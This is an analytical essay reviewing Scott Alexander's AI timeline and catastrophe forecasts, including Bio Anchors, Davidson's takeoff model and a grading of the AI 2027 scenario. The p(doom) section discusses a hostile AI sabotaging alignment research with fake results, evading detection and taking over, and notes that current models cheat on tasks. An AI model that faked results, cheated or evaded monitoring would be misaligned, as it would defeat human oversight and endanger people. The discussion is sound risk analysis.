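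The example assumes that the copies never have to wait for anything, but a training run takes months and a chip factory takes years. Davidson handled this with a formula from economics in which one parameter sets how much the tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest. He set it so that these bottlenecks matter a good deal. Even so, in his median scenario AI went from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in only about three years. AI that was clearly superhuman followed within another year. His median date for AI that could do every job was 2043.

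Alexander suspected that forecasters, including Davidson, fit their models to prevailing opinion. This can happen without cheating, because a modeller who gets a bizarre answer rechecks the assumptions and stops once the answer looks sane. In 2023 most people who had thought about the question expected human-level AI in the 2030s or early 2040s, and Davidson's estimate of 2043 was close enough to that. Alexander was less suspicious of the estimate of a three-year takeoff, because there was no settled opinion for Davidson to match.

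He also noticed that the dates were inconsistent. Cotra had by then moved her own median to 2040, partly for reasons unrelated to Davidson's work. Adding AI's help with research to her newer numbers should have given a date before 2040. Davidson expected investors to recognise AI's potential and sharply increase their spending in 2034. Alexander thought this was far too late and wondered whether the surge had already started. He was right, as AI companies have since built data centres on an enormous scale.

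### Surveys, markets and models

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander asked whether anyone could forecast AI well. He started with Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers. The 2016 respondents had put six milestones too early and six too late, about what one would hope for from median forecasts. When Grace repeated the questions in 2022, nine milestones came earlier than the new panel expected and none came later. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Its median date for AI that could win at top-level poker was 2027, though an AI had beaten champions in 2019.

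Alexander suspected that people answer such questions by naming a number of years that sounds reasonable, rather than by working out a date. If "about six years" sounds right for a hard but possible task, experts will say it in both 2016 and 2022. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, halfway between staying fixed and moving the full six years. The wording of the question had an even larger effect. When Grace asked the 2016 experts about automating every occupation instead of every task, their median prediction moved from 2061 to 2138.

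Alexander also writes a series about prediction markets called Mantic Monday, but forecasting sites did not impress him much on this question. On Metaculus, the predicted date for an easier version of general AI started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, and rose again. It then dropped sharply in April 2022, probably because of PaLM, a Google language model that worked much like GPT-3 but used more computing power. Alexander complained that the forecasters had cut twenty years from their estimate, restored fifteen "for approximately no reason", and then cut even more because of papers that only confirmed what most of them already thought.

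He still advised readers to accept the range that all three methods roughly gave, with AI able to do anything humans can do arriving in 10 to 40 years, between 2033 and 2063. He thought anyone who adjusted the range to correct for other people's bias would do worse. His current median of 2034 is for AGI, a somewhat easier standard, but the comparison suggests that deferring to that range in 2023 gave him a date he would now consider late.

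### The 2026 post-mortem

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander returned to Cotra's report and wrote that an AGI date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". He relied on John Crox's comparison of Davidson's assumptions with figures from Epoch, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Alexander applied most of it to Cotra's assumptions as well.

| | Expected by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's figures |
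|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in physical computation | about 2.8 times (implied) | 3.6 times |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Time to cross twelve orders of magnitude | about 22 years | about 12 years |

The last row shows when effective compute would have grown by twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 12 / log₁₀ *g* years if it grows *g* times a year. Counting from 2020, this gives 2042 at the expected rate and 2032 at the observed one. The calculation is crude, because Cotra averaged over very different anchors and growth in Davidson's model speeds up as AI helps with research. Still, the two dates are close to Davidson's 2043 and to the 2030 that Crox got when he put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model.

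Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Correcting it alone would shorten the 22 years to 13. She had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown, who in 2020 measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 researchers needed 44 times less, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for human-level AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for something nobody has built. Researchers later found that progress is much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like AlexNet. Her adjustment added to the error, but most of it came from the paper's figure of 1.7 times a year, at which the crossing would still have taken 18 years. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

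Alexander thought she had got nearly everything else right, especially that progress would be smooth and follow computation. He also gave Yudkowsky more credit than in 2022. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning worked quickly or because someone found a better approach, and the first now looks likely.

This verdict may overrate the model. Alexander's evidence that the corrected version works is that 2030 "matches the current vibes", the kind of agreement he had distrusted in 2023. Until AGI exists, nobody can tell whether the anchors were good or their errors happened to cancel, and he admits that luck is possible.

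*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* makes the stronger complaint that the nematodes are a sign that Cotra's guesses had lost their connection to the truth. Rough estimates work when each guess is off by a small factor. For example, five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically give an answer within a factor of five. But the method fails if one guess has no connection to the truth. Alexander had replied in advance that the extreme anchors cancel and that the plausible one in the middle gives almost the same date, which is a better defence of the date than of the method.

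The post also argues that the new approach Yudkowsky predicted has already arrived, in models that perform better by doing more computation while they answer. Alexander had considered this change, which he dates to around 2024, and thought it too small to explain the forecasting model's error. A commenter agreed with him, pointing out that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

Another reader found a problem that Alexander had not heard of. To estimate how efficient AI was in 2020 compared with a brain, Cotra looked at comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. They are therefore weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020, which were supposed to be the model's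 starting point. This matters more the faster algorithms improve. Twenty years of progress at 1.3 times a year is a factor of about 190, but at 3 times a year it is about 3.5 billion. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this problem.

By 2023 Alexander could tell that the dates were too late, but he did not know why, because he had missed the error in the growth rate. The objections he took most seriously in 2022 were about Cotra's method, while others came closer to the error. A blogger called Nostalgebraist pointed out that her forecast for algorithms depended on a single paper, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. In 2023 Alexander repeated Nostalgebraist's main complaint, about Moore's Law, but left out the remark on algorithms. His review of Davidson quoted Davidson as saying that software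 efficiency was doubling about once a year, well above Cotra's rate, but Alexander did not comment on the difference. (The quotation is also hard to reconcile with the 1.3 that Alexander later attributed to both modellers.)

### His own dates

In June 2026 Alexander's median estimate for the arrival of AGI was 2034, with a 25% chance by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045, assuming no catastrophe and no international pause in AI research. He argued that AI is in one sense clever enough already, since it can answer questions in quantum physics that require more intelligence than most office work. It still lacks the ability to stay on track, and it gets confused, loses sight of its situation and makes things up. But the length of task it can complete has been growing exponentially in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and if this continues, AI will reach human level near the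 early end of his range.

He is unsure how much AI will speed up its own development, and calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. A shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress, as could AI's poor ability to keep learning on the job. He gives a 25% chance that human-level AI will arrive after 2045, partly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

Alexander says that for his dates he mostly defers to the current forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and prefers the later dates among them. Part of his reason is what he calls cowardice about departing from outside opinion. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) conditions its forecasts on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation or caution could make the real dates later.

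Alexander also described a "modal scenario", in which AGI arrives in 2031 and automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. Around the same time, AI becomes able to produce a century's worth of new technology in a year. The word "modal" doesn't quite fit his probabilities. He gave a 25% chance of AGI arriving in the eighteen months to the end of 2027 and only another 25% to the next seven years, so 2031 is a reasonable middle case but probably not the most likely single year.

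He expects AI to improve faster than employers adopt it. His median estimates are four years from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and ten years from AGI to AI that actually does half of knowledge-work jobs.

The end of 2027 will be the first test of Alexander's forecast, but a weak one, because he gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by then. If it hasn't arrived and he learns nothing else, he would have to move his median from 2034 to about 2039 to stay consistent with his own probabilities, though critics might accuse him of pushing the date back.

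### The chance of catastrophe

People use p(doom) for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, but they mean different catastrophes. Alexander bases his on a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. His median estimate is that this point will come ten years after AGI. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to eliminate humanity. He would raise that to 50% if companies took only the precautions that ordinary business incentives encourage.

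The 20% leaves out other lasting harm. If humanity survives, Alexander sees a 30% chance that something else permanently limits its future, such as a partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or engineered plague on the way to superintelligence. That puts the chance of either kind of disaster at 44% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30). The extra 24 percentage points cover very different futures. Alexander thinks that even a dictator with superintelligent AI would probably let most people live well, because he would be secure and have little reason to be cruel.

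Alexander calls himself more optimistic than the average person who thinks about AI safety. Current language models seem surprisingly friendly to him, and they understand human values better than earlier theorists expected. He also hopes that AI will work out how to control AI. Millions of copies of a system no smarter than the best human researchers might find a solution before any AI becomes powerful enough to take over. A hostile AI would have trouble sabotaging this work, because it would need real results to pass its own goals on to its successor and convincing fake ones to show humans. Alexander thinks people could catch it by using lie detectors, studying its internal workings or setting AIs against each other.

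More pessimistic researchers reply that values like ours are a tiny fraction of those an AI could have, and that current models already cheat on their tasks. Research on controlling AI may also be unusually hard to automate, because it is partly philosophical and has few clear right answers to train on, so an AI might learn to fake it before it could do it well. Alexander takes these arguments seriously and admits that his optimism is "probably because I don't understand these techniques well enough". He notes that most specialists in the technical details are more worried than he is, while most ordinary AI experts are less worried, and he gives the two groups about equal weight. This is a defensible method, but it makes his 20% estimate partly a compromise between other people's opinions.

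He also kept the figure at 20% after he came to think a pause in AI development was realistic. He now gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. Multiplying 20% by the remaining 60% chance of no such pause would give 12%. He rejects this calculation because he thinks a pause is most likely in worlds that were already safer and would mainly delay the danger. His unrounded estimates are a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it once he accounts for the chance of one. He rounds both to 20% because people get annoyed by numbers like 18%. He concedes that this may be "over-attachment to a certain number with socially useful properties", since 20% sounds neither too high nor too low.

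## AI 2027: what it predicted, how it has fared and what Alexander himself believed

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story that follows the development of AI month by month until machines surpass humans at everything. The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. He and Alexander wrote the story with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They call it their "best guess" and say they aimed for predictive accuracy, though it is only one of many possible futures.

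Alexander joined the AI 2027 team in October 2024 as a part-time volunteer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote that he could not take credit for the forecast, or even for most of the writing and publicity. The team's description, which Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, credits him with rewriting their content "in an engaging style". On the day of publication, he told Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that when he first read the scenario it was "a giant, giant spreadsheet". The numbers are therefore mostly his co-authors', and it would be a mistake to score them as his.

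Alexander trusted the team partly because of a 2021 post in which Kokotajlo predicted the next five years of AI. "He got it all right," Alexander wrote, though he listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in late 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Kokotajlo told Patel that Alexander was overselling the post.

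### Scenario and median

A scenario describes one path, while a median forecast accounts for every path the forecaster considers possible. Their dates can differ widely even if every step of the scenario is plausible. Suppose a project has four steps, and each takes three months with 60% probability and a year with 40%. A writer who picks the likeliest outcome each time finishes the story in 12 months. But the chance of finishing that fast is 13% (0.6⁴), and the median is 30 months.

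The authors knew their median forecasts were later than the dates in the scenario. While they were working on it, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, moved from 2027 to 2028. According to Alexander, they left the scenario at 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that was the most likely single year, and "because it would be annoying to change".

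AI 2027 confusingly calls the events of 2027 "roughly our median guess". The guess is about how long AI will take to get from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks, not when that process will start. AI 2027 says the process could go up to five times slower or faster.

### What the scenario predicts

The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which builds AI to speed up its own research. The authors measure the effect with a multiplier. At 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier applies only to progress from better algorithms. They attributed about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) praises the authors for putting this feedback loop at the centre of the scenario.

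The table compares the main claims about the period up to mid-2026 with the authors' later judgments. SWE-bench Verified tests how well AI fixes real software bugs.

| When | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents run errands such as ordering food, but few people use them | Much the same |
| Mid-2025 | Best SWE-bench Verified score is 85% | 74.5% |
| June 2025 | Leading company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI was worth this in October |
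| End of 2025 | Leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | OpenAI had about $20 billion |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Leading US company was 0–2 months ahead |
| Early 2026 | AI automates much coding and makes algorithms improve 50% faster | Description of coding was close, but the speed-up was smaller |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to merge its AI companies into a national project | No sign of this |
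| Mid-2026 | Best Chinese models are six months behind | About four months |

In AI 2027's scenario for late 2026, the stock market is up 30% for the year, the job market for junior software engineers is poor, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

In the scenario, a model called Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in January 2027, and China steals the model in February. By June, according to Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, human researchers no longer contribute, and by September AI does all the research and progress is 50 times faster. In Alexander's summary, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 and most of the economy is automated by about 2029. If AI is misaligned, it could turn on humans as early as 2030. The scenario also has a second, more hopeful ending in which development slows down.

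AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extends straight trend lines. The gradings so far have therefore tested only the easier part of the forecast.

### The gradings

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives as its main result a pace multiplier of about 0.65 for February 2026, meaning that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario reaches full coding automation at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, that would take 32 months (21 divided by 0.65), until the end of 2027, and superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so their adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

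The multiplier depends on how the predictions are combined. A plain average of all fifteen gives 0.75 and the median is 0.84, but seven of the fifteen are about computing power, which had mostly kept pace with the scenario. The authors instead averaged by category and got 0.58 to 0.66, which makes their scenario look less accurate than the other two methods do.

AI 2027's error on SWE-bench was bigger than it looks from comparing the predicted and actual scores, because the best score was already 72% at the time of writing. AI 2027 predicted a gain of 13 points in a few months, and AI companies achieved 2.5. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress, predicting 88% for the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%.

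AI was also speeding up research much less than the scenario assumed. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source programmers worked more slowly when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The AI 2027 team lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research when the scenario was published, and by the end of the year thought the speed-up had only reached about the level at which the scenario began. The blog Second Thoughts put the speed-up at 17% of the prediction and objected that benchmark scores and data centres were raising the overall figure. This is a good criticism, because the whole scenario depends on AI accelerating research.

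The coding time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, here 80%. It gave two results, depending on which predicted curve was used. The authors compared METR's measurements with a typical run of their April 2025 model, one that reaches superhuman coding in March 2027, and got a multiplier of 1.04. They had also shared an erroneous graph whose curve rose faster than the model's, and the multiplier is 0.66 when the measurements are compared with that curve.

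The lower figure is the fairer test of the authors' public predictions. The higher one is better evidence of whether coding automation could still come in 2027, but it is weak evidence, because the curve is supposed to steepen later and a slower forecast might have looked similar so far. The group's two models also give different forecasts for the end of 2026. In runs that match the scenario's speed, the old model reaches tasks that take about three working weeks, and the newer one reaches tasks that take about a year.

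In a note added in July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised the overall multiplier to about 0.75, and the group's August update gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9. Part of the increase came from a change in the calculation rather than from faster progress. They had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which they had done badly, and the late-2025 computing figures, on which they had done well. They named public attention to AI as their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase.

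AI 2027 predicted that by the end of 2026 the leading company would have $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. To meet those figures, OpenAI's revenue would have to reach 2.75 times its late-2025 level and its valuation five times. The revenue prediction looks likelier to come true. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion by early 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A member of the AI 2027 team also told Second Thoughts that the leading companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. The valuation was already behind the scenario in 2025. Anthropic was due to list on the stock market on 19 November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), so at least one candidate for leading company should now have a public market valuation.

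### How the authors' dates moved

The team did not fully trust its own model even at publication. The model's median date for superhuman coding was December 2028, but Lifland gave 2030 because he thought the model might be wrong. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the research, expected superhuman coding in the early 2030s.

In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic called titotal attacked the model in detail. One of the main disputes was over the assumption that each doubling of the coding time horizon might come faster than the last. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes five months, the time horizon becomes unlimited in 50 months, whether the AI starts with tasks of one second or one hour. With this assumption, the model predicts superhuman coding fairly soon almost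 regardless of how capable today's AI is. The blogger Nostalgebraist added that the model gave people who doubted a coming intelligence explosion no reason to change their minds.

Lifland and Kokotajlo corrected the model with titotal. In July, Lifland moved his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because of METR's trial. In November, he moved it to 2035 because of early results from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presents that model, along with cruder checks on it. One check extrapolates the leading companies' revenue, then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

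In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction and shortened their timelines. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding, the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons, and both men lowered their estimates of how long time horizons take to double, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, a large change that he made because one model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

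The August update moved the dates slightly earlier and relied more on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put this speedup at 2x, assumed that the amount above 1x doubles every five months, and expected automated coding at 20x. Growing that amount from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. The calculation is easy to check, but some of its inputs come from Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity.

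Three months later the dates moved much further. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had made progress 1.7 times faster, a speedup that AI 2027 had placed five months later. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance. The scenario now looked too slow on this measure, although in February it had looked far too fast.

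The update reports that all its authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The authors' estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

These forecasts depend heavily on one assessment of one company. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, AI's share of the acceleration would make progress only about 1.2 times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the result matched what the companies had been saying and emphasised that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

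Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely confirmed METR's findings but came to think people were reading too much into them. He argues that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. He also notes that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often accept that AI will automate AI research but think it will then lack the data to master other fields, a question METR's report does not address. This objection leaves the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher mostly intact but weakens the one about all white-collar work. Opinion has still moved toward AI 2027. Patel was a sceptic going into the 2025 interview but now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

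### What Alexander believed

Alexander disclosed his doubts when AI 2027 came out. In his announcement, he wrote that some of the team, including him, had medians "later in the 2020s or early 2030s", and he suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". That means a 20% chance that things would go at least as fast.

In June 2026 Alexander wrote that he had not changed his mind since then. As evidence, he quoted the sentence about medians, which matches the 2025 announcement, and a remark that he saw "only like 20% chance" of things going as fast as the scenario. That 20% matches the announcement's 80th percentile and is close to the 25% he now gives to AGI by the end of 2027.

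The claim is harder to check for Alexander's own median. The 2025 range covered several people, and his current median of 2034 is at or slightly past its late end, so his own date could have moved later by some years without contradicting what he wrote. The announcement also includes the phrase "our 3-5 year timeline", which would mean 2028 to 2030. In 2026 he called the scenario's timeline "slightly faster than my median", although the two are about seven years apart.

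He also disagreed with the scenario about what happens after human-level AI. In AI 2027, most of the economy is automated about two years later. Alexander said in 2025 that he expected automation to go more slowly, and in 2026 he gave only a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of AGI. If the speed of automation were independent of when AGI arrives, the chance of both AGI by the end of 2027 and such rapid automation would be about 6%. The two are probably linked, because AI could help companies adopt AI, but his 20% makes most sense as a forecast of the technology alone.

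Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", think even Alexander expects AI to change the world too quickly. They argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly however capable the models are. Alexander replied in July 2025 that people were already taking up AI unusually fast. He partly accepts their point in his later estimates. He notes that personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs, and his median estimate for AI is half that. He also gives a 25% chance that AGI will arrive after 2045, partly as a concession to Narayanan and Kapoor's team, who seem to think such late dates possible.

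Within the AI Futures Project, Alexander prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly because Kokotajlo's depend on a long argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow the improvement of algorithms, and Alexander says he can't entirely follow it. But Lifland has now moved his date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Alexander gave his median of 2034 five months before that change, and if he still defers to the group, his median should now be a good deal earlier.

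The title and the publicity conveyed more confidence than most of the authors had. *thoughts on ai 2027* observed that almost nobody connected with the project seemed to expect things to go as fast as it depicts. The date in the title and the month-by-month plot weaken any hedge in the text. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026) that scenarios appeal partly because they feel "more pressing or real" than abstract arguments. A story that feels real also tends to seem more probable than it is. The page for Patel's podcast presented the date as settled, promising to cover every month until "the 2027 intelligence explosion".

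Alexander hedged the forecast. He subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and told Patel that the median outcome for such a forecast is "being totally humiliated". He also played down his own expertise, comparing his part in the podcast to that of a Hollywood actor discussing a famine with an aid expert. His hedges were on his blog, where many of the scenario's readers would not have seen them. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note near the top of the scenario's site explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.
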